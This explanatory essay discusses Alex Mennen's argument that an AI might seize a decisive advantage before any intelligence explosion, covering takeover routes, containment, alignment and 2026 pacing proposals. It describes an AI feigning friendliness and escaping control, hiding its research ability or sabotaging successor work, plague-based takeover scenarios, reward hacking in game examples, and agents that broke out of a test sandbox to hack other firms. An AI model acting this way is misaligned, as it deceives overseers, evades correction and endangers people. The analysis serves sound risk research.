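# Alex Mennen's "Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion"

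## What did the post argue, and what was it answering?

*Existential risk from AI without an intelligence explosion* is a short essay by Alex Mennen, posted on 25 May 2017 on LessWrong, a forum with much discussion of AI risk, and copied from a personal blog. Writers on the subject usually assumed that an AI would first become able to set off runaway improvement in AI, and that this improvement would make it possible for the AI to take over the world. Mennen saw no strong reason to be confident of that order, and argued that the sensible precautions would differ if an AI could take over the world before it could set off runaway improvement.

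"Existential risk" in the title means the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential. Mennen wrote for readers who already knew this term and the field's other vocabulary, much of which comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014).

### The intelligence explosion

An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which an AI builds a more capable AI, which builds a still more capable one, until the result far surpasses humans. The statistician I. J. Good proposed the idea in 1965, in a passage quoted in John Burden's history of the field, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (2023). Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, he reasoned, the machine could design better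 machines, and an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Good added that this would be the last invention humans needed to make, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good defined his machine as better than people at every intellectual task, so it would surpass them at AI design and at strategy at the same time. One skill could come before the other only in a machine whose abilities are uneven.

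Bostrom turned Good's idea into a rough model of growth. Katja Grace, who led an online reading group on the book in 2014, summarised it in *Superintelligence 6*. In this model, a system's intelligence grows at a rate equal to "optimization power" (the effort that goes into improving the system) divided by "recalcitrance" (how hard the system is to improve). At first human researchers supply most of the effort. Past a point that Bostrom calls the crossover, the system itself supplies most of it, and since a smarter system can supply more, each gain in intelligence adds to the effort behind the next.

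Grace gives an example that shows how far ordinary tools are from that point. Suppose Google makes its search product 10% faster, and its employees spend about 0.5% of their working hours searching. The company then saves 0.05% of its work time, and its next improvement comes 1.0005 times as fast as the last.

Whether the loop runs away also depends on the other half of the fraction. Sebastian Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, worked through the algebra. Let *I* stand for intelligence, and let the effort be α*I* + β, where α*I* is the system's own contribution and β is that of outside researchers. If recalcitrance is a constant *k*, then

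d*I*/d*t* = (α*I* + β) / *k*

and intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance also rises linearly with intelligence, say because the system finds the easy improvements first and has to search harder for the rest, the growth rate settles towards a constant. Intelligence then climbs in a straight line and nothing explodes.

"Takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far superhuman AI. Bostrom called it fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. He thought a fast or moderate takeoff was likely. Grace set out his argument in ten steps and did not think it held.

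### Decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom's other key term, "decisive strategic advantage", means a lead, technological or otherwise, large enough to allow complete world domination. The size of the lead depends on the time gap between the front runner and its rivals. *Superintelligence 7* (Katja Grace, 2014) reports Bostrom's estimate that this gap ran from a few months to a few years in past technological races. If takeoff lasts only days, the leading project can finish before the next one starts, whereas a takeoff lasting decades gives rivals time to catch up or copy it.

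The AI researcher Paul Christiano dissented in the same instalment of the reading group. He argued that new technologies normally spread because an inventor gains more by selling or leasing them than by hoarding them. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need about a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. An intelligence explosion could produce a jump of that size, which helps explain why it was so central to the standard account.

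An agent with a decisive strategic advantage may use it to form a singleton, Bostrom's (2005) term in *What is a Singleton?* for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can block any threat to its supremacy. A democratic world republic or a world dictatorship would qualify. In a multipolar outcome, several agents hold power and none of them dominates. Such an outcome is possible even with very capable AI. Grace points out that all the copies of an AI program could together outperform the rest of humanity and still have no decisive advantage, because different people might control different copies.

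Alignment and containment are two approaches to keeping AI safe. Alignment means making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend. Containment means limiting what an AI can do or reach, whatever its goals are, for example by keeping it off the internet.

### The chain that Mennen questioned

Together, these ideas describe a sequence in which an AI improves itself, becomes vastly superior to humans, and then takes over. Bostrom's takeover scenario, which Grace summarised in *Superintelligence 8*, follows this sequence closely. Researchers build a "seed" AI that gets better at improving itself until it becomes the main source of its own improvement, and an intelligence explosion follows. The AI then prepares in secret, pretending to be friendly and escaping human control if it needs to. Finally, it acts openly, perhaps killing humans at the outset to remove opposition.

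Bostrom listed six "superpowers" that would matter to an AI seeking control: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, manipulating people, hacking, researching new technology and making money. An AI has one of these superpowers only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined ability of the rest of civilisation. Bostrom accepted that AIs might have very different skills. Mennen reconsidered the step in Bostrom's scenario where the AI nonetheless amplifies its intelligence first, then uses it to develop whichever of the other five superpowers it lacks.

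Other critics questioned the last step, from superior intelligence to power. Grace quotes the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who suggested that a supercomputer might be more intelligent than humans without having power over them, just as an elephant has a bigger brain than a mouse but doesn't control it.

Mennen called it the "default assumption" that an intelligence explosion would come before an AI catastrophe, and writing by Eliezer Yudkowsky and his institute supports this. Burden quotes an early "default scenario" of Yudkowsky's, in which the first self-modifying AI to exceed human intelligence gains nearly absolute physical power over the world as a direct result of how fast it improves itself. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 (it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2012). The institute also described its purpose in terms of the intelligence explosion,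 saying that it did not know exactly when the explosion would occur but wanted the consequences to be good.

### Krakovna's essay of 2015

Mennen's starting point was *Risks From General Artificial Intelligence Without an Intelligence Explosion* (Krakovna, 2015), an essay by the machine learning researcher Victoria Krakovna. The Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks, published it on 30 November 2015. Krakovna complained that sceptics dismissed AI risk as a whole because one scenario, an intelligence explosion, sounds like science fiction. Unlike Good, she was not certain that an explosion would happen, though she thought it "relatively likely". She said that she would expect general AI (AI able to do most tasks that humans can) to pose an existential risk even if she knew that an explosion was impossible.

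The first of her six reasons is human incentives. Researchers, companies and governments all gain by building the most powerful AI they can as quickly as they can, and there is no particular reason to think that human intelligence is the limit. People would therefore keep improving AI past the human level, even if it couldn't improve itself.

Her next reason is that, whatever its final goal, an advanced AI would by default develop drives to preserve itself, acquire resources and keep its objectives unchanged. Humans routinely destroy animal habitats for natural resources, and an AI with any goal would benefit from more data centres.

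Krakovna then noted that even narrow systems produce unintended consequences. In one experiment, a genetic algorithm, a program that develops designs through variation and selection, was meant to make an oscillator on a configurable circuit board. Instead, it made a crude radio that picked up an oscillating signal from nearby computers. A more powerful and opaque system would probably produce far worse surprises.

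Two of the reasons concern human values. The first is that values are hard to specify. Krakovna cited the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that if an objective leaves out something people care about, an optimiser is likely to push that thing to an extreme. For example, a self-driving car told only to reach the airport as fast as possible might disregard speed limits and pedestrians. The second is that an AI could understand human values perfectly without adopting them, just as humans understand what evolution "rewarded" them for and still eat sugar.

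The last reason is that a general AI would be hard to contain. With internet access, it could hack thousands of computers and copy itself onto them. Large AI systems tend to run on clusters or in the cloud, which makes them inconvenient to isolate, so many researchers would be tempted to skip this precaution.

Krakovna also disputed the idea that without an explosion AI would progress slowly enough for people to stay in control. She wrote that governments and universities respond slowly to change and might fail to keep up with an AI that took months or even years to reach human-level or superhuman intelligence. Humans are also poor at coordinating. Even if they kept control over the rate of improvement, bad actors or overeager researchers could let it go too far.

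Benthall's paper, which appeared about three months before Mennen's post, is a careful example of the reasoning that Krakovna objected to. Benthall broke Bostrom's case into numbered propositions and attacked the ones about self-improvement. He argued that self-improvement in any domain partly means getting better at prediction, and that a Bayesian reasoner has only four possible ways to do that. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect. It can calculate faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can revise its prior, the assumptions it holds before it sees any data, but not intelligently. It can get better data, but this requires dealing with the outside world, where further gains may become increasingly difficult. Benthall concluded that self-modification alone would not produce an intelligence explosion. He conceded that the argument is not decisive, but still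 advised people who worry about AI to turn their attention to policy on data access and storage.

The step from "no explosion" to "little risk" is flawed. Benthall provisionally accepted that a system with enough intelligence relative to its rivals would gain a decisive strategic advantage, and took from Bostrom the claim that an explosion would probably produce such an advantage. Neither claim implies that an explosion is the only way to gain that advantage. Humans could instead supply a system with fast hardware and good data.

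Others shared Krakovna's view that the explosion dominated the discussion too much. In *How To Create an Intelligence Explosion*, Thomas Dietterich (2015) objected that the metaphor made AI researchers sound as if they were handling a substance, "Smartonium", that would start a chain reaction if enough of it were gathered in one place. A decade later, Michael Nielsen (2025) made a similar complaint about a different scenario, arguing in the text of a talk that many people mistakenly dismiss existential risk because they find a rogue superintelligence implausible. Nielsen sees a greater danger in the power that such technology would give to whoever has it.

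### What Mennen added

Krakovna's essay gives reasons why a general AI might have bad goals and why people might fail to restrain it, but it does not say how an AI that had never gone through an intelligence explosion would overpower humanity. Mennen set out to look at that "in slightly more detail", noting that Kaj Sotala, another writer on AI risk, had also discussed it. The post compares two thresholds. An AI starts an intelligence explosion when it is sufficiently better than human AI researchers at creating AI and is motivated to do so. It attains a decisive strategic advantage when its ability to "optimize the universe", meaning to steer events towards its own goals, sufficiently exceeds humanity's. If AIs cross the first threshold sooner, the world is on the explosion-first path, and the advantage follows soon after. If they cross the second sooner, it is on the advantage-first path.

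Mennen offered only a "plausibility argument" for the less familiar order, advantage-first, and did not say that an explosion was impossible or even unlikely. Under advantage-first, an explosion could still come later, if the AI improved itself after taking over. The post separates that case from one in which the AI never undergoes an explosion, because some of its conclusions apply only to the second.

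The post argues that AIs are much better at some cognitive tasks than others, relative to humans, and that programming AIs, which AIs did not yet do well in 2017, might turn out to be one of the hardest for them. An AI with significantly but not vastly superhuman skill in some domains might still find a route to power that no human would think of, or build machines that could outcompete people. An AI might also decline to build a more capable successor because it faced the same alignment problem as its makers and could not make the successor share its preferences.

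Mennen then turns to policy. An AI that tries to take over without a prior intelligence explosion would have a smaller advantage over humans and would be more likely to fail, so containment would probably be more useful against it. Its dangers might also be easier to see coming, which gives people working far in advance a reason to concentrate on the risks that begin with an explosion. Alignment would probably be easier too, so it might make sense to try to lower the chance of an explosion, although some ways of doing so could make the AI harder to align. The post ends with a point Mennen added after a reader raised it in the comments. Without an explosion, AIs would probably gain their advantage over humans much more slowly, so several might gain it together, with none dominant over the others.

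## Could an AI take over before it could start an intelligence explosion?

### The two thresholds

Mennen sets the threshold for starting an intelligence explosion relative to human AI researchers and the threshold for taking over relative to humanity as a whole, but doesn't quantify how far an AI has to exceed either group. Which threshold an AI crosses first depends on how far its skills at AI research and at taking over are from their thresholds, and on how fast each skill grows.

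Here is an example with invented numbers. A research skill of 1 means that the AI matches the whole AI research profession, and a takeover skill of 1 means that it matches all of humanity. Suppose that an intelligence explosion needs a research skill of 2, that a takeover needs a takeover skill of 5, and that human developers double both skills every year. A skill that starts at *s* then reaches a threshold *T* after log₂(*T*/*s*) years.

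| | Research skill at start | Takeover skill at start | Explosion possible after | Takeover possible after | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A | 0.25 | 0.1 | 3.0 years | 5.6 years | Explosion-first |
| Case B | 0.05 | 0.5 | 5.3 years | 3.3 years | Advantage-first |

In case A, the explosion begins after three years and also raises the AI's takeover skill, so the AI gains a decisive advantage well before year 5.6. In case B, the AI can take over after 3.3 years, when its research skill is only 0.5, or half that of human researchers at building AIs.

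Mennen argued that an AI might be able to take over the world before it could start an intelligence explosion, because programming AIs might be unusually hard for AIs. Mennen granted that taking over the world might also be especially hard for them, but saw no strong reason to be confident that it would be the harder of the two.

This argument puts the burden of proof on anyone who is sure that an AI could start an intelligence explosion before it could take over, but it gives no positive reason to expect the reverse. It also leaves out the difference between surpassing AI researchers, which would let an AI start an explosion, and surpassing humanity, which would let it take over. AI researchers are a small profession, while humanity includes every government, army and company, along with their tools, some of which are AIs. Other things being equal, an AI that improves steadily at everything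 should overtake the researchers first.

### An AI with its own alignment problem

Mennen's second argument is that an AI might decline to build a successor it could not align, because from the AI's point of view the successor would be a misaligned superintelligence. This argument does not depend on whether taking over is harder than starting an intelligence explosion.

If the AI in case A could start an explosion after three years but waited another three, it would cross the takeover threshold at 5.6 years, before the explosion began instead of after. This requires its takeover skill to keep growing by other means. A commenter, turchin, suggested that it could, since a gradual build-up of hardware, training and knowledge might produce mildly superhuman abilities without an explosion.

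Mennen thought an AI with an explicit description of its preferences was unlikely to face this obstacle, presumably because it could give the same description to its successor. Humans have no such description, and neither did most AI systems in 2017. Today's language models don't have one either, because their dispositions come from training.

An anonymous commenter doubted that even a written goal would make an AI predictable without a lot more work. A goal is written in terms of its maker's categories, and it keeps its meaning only if the new system divides the world the same way. People have no formal specification of their own categories, which also change over time. If the commenter is right, the obstacle applies more widely than Mennen supposed, since even an AI with explicit preferences could not be sure of passing them on intact. The commenter also suspected that intelligence may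 have to program itself at a low, subconscious level, which would make deliberate self-improvement hard. The commenter advised planning for a future without a sudden takeoff.

turchin agreed that an AI might refuse to create a new version of itself, but expected it to develop by an "evolutionary" path instead, gaining capability more slowly. On this view, the alignment problem would slow self-improvement without stopping it.

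The argument is weaker if the AI doesn't get to decide whether a successor is built. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) described a research organisation that uses AI agents all day, but where people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. To prevent a successor, an AI in that position would have to hide its research ability or sabotage the work. Rival developers, who have the incentives Krakovna described, would carry on with other AIs. The AI's reluctance could therefore delay an explosion for years only if it already had much control over AI development, or if most other advanced AIs were reluctant too.

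### How large an edge would a takeover need?

An AI that is only moderately superhuman could take either of Mennen's two routes to power, exploiting an unnoticed vulnerability or using superior engineering. Mennen suggested molecular manufacturing as a possible field for the engineering route, and noted that the AI would first have to obtain the necessary resources.

Readers suggested other routes. The anonymous commenter imagined an AI that provoked a nuclear war, survived it and developed faster than humans in the aftermath. turchin noted that a fairly simple program could kill everybody by helping one person engineer many deadly viruses. That would not require any AI to cross either threshold.

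Kaj Sotala's 2016 essay *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*, which Mennen linked to, makes the most developed case that a small edge might be enough. Sotala argued that a fast takeoff would be sufficient for a rapid decisive advantage but isn't necessary. He proposed asking which skills an AI has to master, and at what level relative to humans. The AI needs some offensive capability that overcomes humanity's defences. An AI that is vastly superior in every respect can be assumed to have it, which Sotala thought was why most earlier analyses had focused on fast takeoffs.

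In his example, an AI becomes better at biological attack than humanity is at biological defence, but is only moderately skilled at logistics and production. It releases plagues that devastate society, then uses drone factories that it bought legally to build its own infrastructure and take over abandoned facilities. Sotala drew on the security writer Bruce Schneier, who argued that attackers adopt new technology sooner than defenders and that destroying something is easier than protecting it. An attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to succeed every time. But Schneier added that society usually wins, because attackers can't do enough damage to bring down the underlying social system.

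If Sotala is right, an AI could take over by matching much less than "all of humanity", because it has to beat only one kind of defence. In case A, cutting the takeover threshold from 5 to 0.5 makes a takeover possible after 2.3 years instead of 5.6, which is before the explosion.

Sotala also identified a requirement that raises the threshold. An AI that runs on electricity from human-operated power plants gains little by destroying civilisation unless it can run plants of its own, so it must be able to rebuild as well as attack. But an AI that expected humans to destroy it might attack before it was sure it could rebuild. One that could aim its attacks precisely, sparing the resources it shared with humans, would also have less reason to hold back. The AI researcher Vadim Kosoy commented that an AI's dependence on people will offer less protection over time, since growing automation makes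 it easier for an AI to survive without them.

The skill an AI would need to take over also depends on its goals. Sotala contrasted an AI whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi, which could accept the end of civilisation, with one whose goal is the happiness of people now alive. The second would have to take control without killing many of them, which probably requires more sophisticated abilities.

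In a comment on Mennen's post, dogiv argued that an AI would need considerably superhuman ability to take over, because it would have to defeat humans and their AI tools together. Dogiv thought people probably already use narrow AI (AI built for a single kind of task) to help with strategic planning, and probably do so in secret. Without an intelligence explosion, dogiv expected an AI to need a great deal of time and resources to reach that level. In case B, raising the takeover threshold from 5 to 25 delays a possible takeover to 5.6 years, so the intelligence explosion again comes first. Another commenter, Yosarian2, added that brain–computer interfaces and other enhancements might let people keep up with AIs for a while.

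### From Go to geopolitics

dogiv was replying to turchin, who had pointed out that AIs were already superhuman at war-like games such as chess and Go. turchin thought that military planning and geopolitics could be seen as games of the same kind, and that an AI able to win at them was imaginable "even on current capabilities". Nothing comparable existed in self-improvement. If skill at Go carried over to world politics, AIs in 2017 were closer to the takeover threshold than to the explosion threshold.

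Two readers doubted that it did. Lumifer replied that the set of possible moves in geopolitics is either undefined or extremely large, whereas Go has a fixed board and fixed rules. ChristianKl distinguished between building a model of a conflict and calculating the best move within it. ChristianKl wrote that the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita seemed to think computers had been better than humans at the calculation for 20 years, but only after people had built the model. Bueno de Mesquita had once proposed that Israel and the Palestinians share their tourism revenue by treaty. ChristianKl did not think an AI like DeepMind's would produce such a move unless a human had thought of it first.

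turchin conceded that AI could not yet model the whole of geopolitics, but suggested that humans might supply a smaller model that worked well enough, or that an AI might use people as an outsourced form of intuition. An AI that automated even part of the modelling would gain an edge in business, politics and war. This is a reasonable reply, but it makes the AI's success depend on human help. Superhuman play at Go was therefore weak evidence that AIs were nearing a takeover, and case B needs better support than that.

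### AI research skill in 2026

Mennen's premise that AIs could not program AIs well is out of date. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had an automated "research intern" that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

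A second post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), followed in November. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the post estimated that agents working without human intervention completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Part of the gain may come from better choices about what to delegate. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision.

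The work also appears to be speeding up AI progress. The evaluation organisation METR examined Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The Rundown AI reports that METR measured improvement on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders cannot check how METR weighed it.

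AI models are weaker at the parts of AI research that need judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of public models for METR, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. In the other, models were worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, works best where a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. It is harder to apply to choices such as which line of research to pursue. OpenAI's researchers also complained of weak judgement, although they credited the company's Codex agent with helping to generate key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

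AIs therefore do not yet meet Mennen's definition, which requires them to surpass human researchers at the whole job. Yet progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed because people and AIs do the job together. The definition compares AIs with researchers, so it leaves out this kind of acceleration, which fits Christiano's view that self-improvement has no sharp threshold.

Even an AI that surpassed human researchers and replaced them entirely might not set off an explosion, which would leave time for advantage-first. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) divided the feedback loop into stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, the labour adds to the total research effort, and the effort produces more capable AI. Davidson concluded from METR's findings that the first stage is much stronger than he had thought and that full automation of AI research is closer. He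 was less sure about the second stage, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could still hold research back, and he updated only moderately towards an explosion.

### Hacking skill and the danger thresholds

Hacking is the skill closest to Mennen's first route, the unnoticed vulnerability, among those that companies now test. In April 2026 Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview was a leap in hacking ability and gave it to selected organisations so that they could secure their software. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure how well a model can exploit a known flaw, and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend.

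The evidence on finding new flaws was less clear. In May, the number of serious vulnerabilities recorded at 21 organisations was 262% above its 2025 baseline, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, a heavily audited code library, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found a significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks. Tom Quinn reported for the news site Digit that these tests could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems. Later models have gone further. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. According to InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026), Astra also found previously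 unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system kernel during expert-led tests, and built working exploits for them.

AI self-improvement seems to be further behind than biology and hacking on the scale that OpenAI uses to decide what safeguards a model needs. In November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) listed tests for "Critical" capability, the highest level, in biology and hacking, but for self-improvement it listed tests for "High", the level below. Anthropic's warnings came in a similar order. It restricted Mythos Preview over hacking in April, and said only in November that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-driven acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that this threshold requires overall progress at twice the earlier sustained rate, plausibly because AI is automating the research.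 Cotra thinks that Anthropic has already crossed it.

The companies set each level separately, to mark the point at which a model could do serious harm and needs stronger safeguards. A "Critical" rating in hacking doesn't measure how close a model is to being able to take over the world. So the fact that a skill useful for takeover triggered warnings before self-improvement did gives less support to advantage-first than it seems to.

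In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue that for serious harm to become an existential catastrophe, it has to spread widely, people have to fail to stop it, and the survivors have to be unable to recover. Evidence for one of these steps is not evidence for the others. A gradual and permanent loss of human control could be an existential catastrophe without such a disaster, but people would still have to lose every realistic way of reversing it.

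An incident at OpenAI shows how far AI still is from being able to take over. In July 2026 the company discovered that AI agents had compromised its own research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, restored it with heavy restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. The agents had got past their makers' defences, as in Mennen's first route, but the company could still turn off the machines.

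## What would the reversed order change for safety work?

Mennen expected that an AI that tried to take over without a prior intelligence explosion would have a smaller lead over humans than a post-explosion AI, and would have gained its abilities more gradually. Most of the post's practical advice follows from these two differences.

### Containment

Mennen thought containment would be more useful against an AI with a smaller lead, but "pretty much hopeless" after an intelligence explosion. It might still be worth finding ways to interrupt an explosion in its early stages.

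Sotala's case that attack is easier than defence points the other way, because a defender has to succeed every time. Suppose an uncontained AI has a 50% chance of success each time it tries to take over, and containment cuts this to 20%. If the AI gets one attempt, containment lowers the risk by 30 percentage points. If it gets ten independent attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, with containment and 99.9% without, so containment lowers the risk by only about 11 points. The benefit of containment therefore depends heavily on whether people notice a failed attempt and stop the AI before it tries again.

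In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the open internet and hacked into at least two other companies. The agents were trying to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Containment failed against AIs that had not been through an intelligence explosion, but OpenAI was able to pause its training. This is consistent with Mennen's claim, which is only that containment works better against such AIs than against post-explosion ones. Researchers have since studied how developers can safely use capable models that may be working against them.

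siIver, a commenter on the post, thought that giving an AI good goals obviously mattered more than containing it, but that developers could always "box" it as well, as far as the box was compatible with what they wanted the AI to do. That condition rules out a lot of containment, because a company whose agents do research all day has to give them access to its code and computers. The more useful the agents are, the more the company loses by isolating them.

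### Warning and timing

Because gradual growth gives more warning, Mennen thought early work might favour explosion-first risks and leave advantage-first ones until later. A commenter on Wei Dai's later LessWrong post, *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, made the same case in terms of money. The commenter argued that if a sudden explosion and a gradual path are equally likely, and warning signs on the gradual path would attract ten times as much funding, early donors should fund work on the sudden explosion, because more reluctant donors will fund the rest later.

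In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now* (August 2017), the economist Robin Hanson made the more sweeping argument that most work on AI risk could wait unless a "foom" was likely. By this he meant a local intelligence explosion, in which one small team's AI becomes better than the rest of the world combined at some key task, such as innovation or theft, within hours to months.

Hanson compared AIs to organisations. Most firms, cities and nations are more powerful and smarter than individuals, yet they remain largely under control. Outsiders control them through law, competition, social norms and politics. They can sue a rogue organisation, stop dealing with it or shut it out of political coalitions, without approving each of its actions or studying its motives in detail. Hanson saw no clear reason why these methods would stop working for AI, unless a single system suddenly outgrew them. The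 only other reason he saw for society to worry now was a wish to keep all future generations under the tight control of the present one.

Mennen wanted to move early effort from one AI risk to another, whereas Hanson doubted that society needed much early effort if foom was unlikely. Hanson's argument doesn't address the advantage-first path, on which a large company might spend years building an AI that could eventually defeat the courts and armies meant to restrain it. Hanson could reply that rival AIs would improve over the same years and help keep the first one in check.

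Dai answered that the work could be urgent even without an intelligence explosion. Property rights might not survive a large gap in ability between AIs and people. Aligned AIs might cost more to design and run, and so never catch up with unaligned ones that came first. AIs might also take over the economy at a pace slow for them but fast for humans, leaving little time to solve the alignment problem.

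In the comments on Dai's post, Hanson replied that solving a problem depends mostly on how many resources people devote to it, not how much time. Another commenter guessed that output in software development equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. The two rules have very different implications for waiting. If a problem would take 10 researchers 20 years, 100 researchers could solve it in two years under Hanson's rule. Under the logarithmic rule, solving it in two years would require a logarithm ten times as large, which means 10¹⁰ researchers, more than the world's population. The same commenter allowed that if the problem needs a single breakthrough that a small team could make, progress might rise in proportion to the number of teams.

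Money and researchers can't do much to speed up a parliament either. Krakovna had already warned that institutions might fail to keep up with AI even over several years. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade. They illustrate the effect on decision-making by imagining the last century running ten times as fast, so that the Cuban Missile Crisis lasts 31 hours and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum.

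They argue that people can leave some problems to a future aligned superintelligence, but others will arrive before it does. Some solutions, such as agreements to share power or reforms of slow institutions, are also possible only in advance. If they are right, people planning early work should consider how long each remedy takes as well as how much warning each danger gives. For example, an advantage-first risk that calls for a treaty also needs early work.

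Mennen's advice was for people working far ahead of the danger. In a September 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson still thought it was too early for much effort. Now that AIs do a growing share of AI research, people can probably no longer safely put off work on the advantage-first risks.

### Alignment

Mennen gave two reasons to expect alignment to be easier without an intelligence explosion. First, people have a better chance of noticing that an AI has gone wrong, and of doing something about it, if it has not suddenly become much more capable than they are. Second, the AI would have less optimisation power, meaning less ability to steer events towards a goal. If people can specify their goals only approximately, a weaker AI is less able to exploit the gap between what they ask for and what they want.

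Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a small example of such a gap. Developers trained a system to win a boat-racing video game by rewarding it for scoring points. The system learned to steer in circles and collect points repeatedly instead of winning the race. A system too weak to discover this trick might have done what its developers wanted.

The two reasons apply to different cases:

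| Order of events | Does monitoring help before the takeover? | Does lower optimisation power help? |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion, then takeover | Very little | No |
| Takeover, then explosion | Yes | Only until the explosion |
| Takeover, and never an explosion | Yes | Yes |

In the middle case, an AI with slightly wrong goals takes over while it is only moderately superhuman, and improves itself afterwards. By then nobody can correct it, and its new abilities let it pursue those goals to extremes. People have a better chance of catching the fault before the takeover than they would if the intelligence explosion came first, but if they miss it, the result could be as bad.

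Monitoring also works only if faults are visible. Bales and colleagues discuss "deceptive alignment", in which an AI appears safe during development and becomes dangerous once deployed. Faults can also stay hidden without deception. In another of their examples, researchers trained an AI to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. It learned to pick up shields, which helped, but it kept picking them up where there were no monsters. Watching it only among monsters would not have revealed the mistake. Slower progress gives people more time to test an AI in different conditions, but the conditions that matter most, in which it could seize power, are hard to test safely.

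### Slowing down AI-built AI

If AIs are easier to contain and align without an intelligence explosion, it may be worth making one less likely. Mennen distinguished between preventing an explosion before an AI takes over and preventing one for good, which might be much harder.

Mennen saw that some ways of doing this could backfire. An AI without an explicit description of its preferences is less likely to start an intelligence explosion, because it would face its own alignment problem when building a successor. But its makers would also find it harder to align, because they can't simply read its preferences or write in better ones.

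The proposals of 2026 avoid this trade-off because they would restrain developers without changing the form of an AI's preferences. In July, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that senior executives were among the signatories. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stressed that the signatories wanted mechanisms for future use, not an immediate slowdown. Slowing down is difficult because every company and country is under pressure not to do so alone, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* explains.

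Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the letter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further in September and called for slower improvement in AI capabilities, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined legislation in November, including "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which the loop behind an intelligence explosion runs without human help. He still considered a complete stop or pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

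The speed limit would require a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one, according to VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026). Anthropic is starting with 14 days, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

To see how a wait would affect a runaway loop, suppose that the first generation of AI takes 120 days to develop and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. Six generations would then take about 236 days, and an endless series would take no more than 240.

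| Wait after each generation | Time for six generations |
|---|---|
| None | 236 days |
| 14 days | 320 days |
| 60 days | 596 days |
| 90 days | 776 days |

The wait matters more as the loop speeds up, because it sets a minimum time for each generation however good the AI becomes at research. The actual delay would be shorter than these figures, which assume that all research stops during the wait. In practice, people and older models would keep working.

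Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14 days almost indescribably inadequate. He compared Amodei to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon who offers to slow to 85 when the only safe course is to stop.

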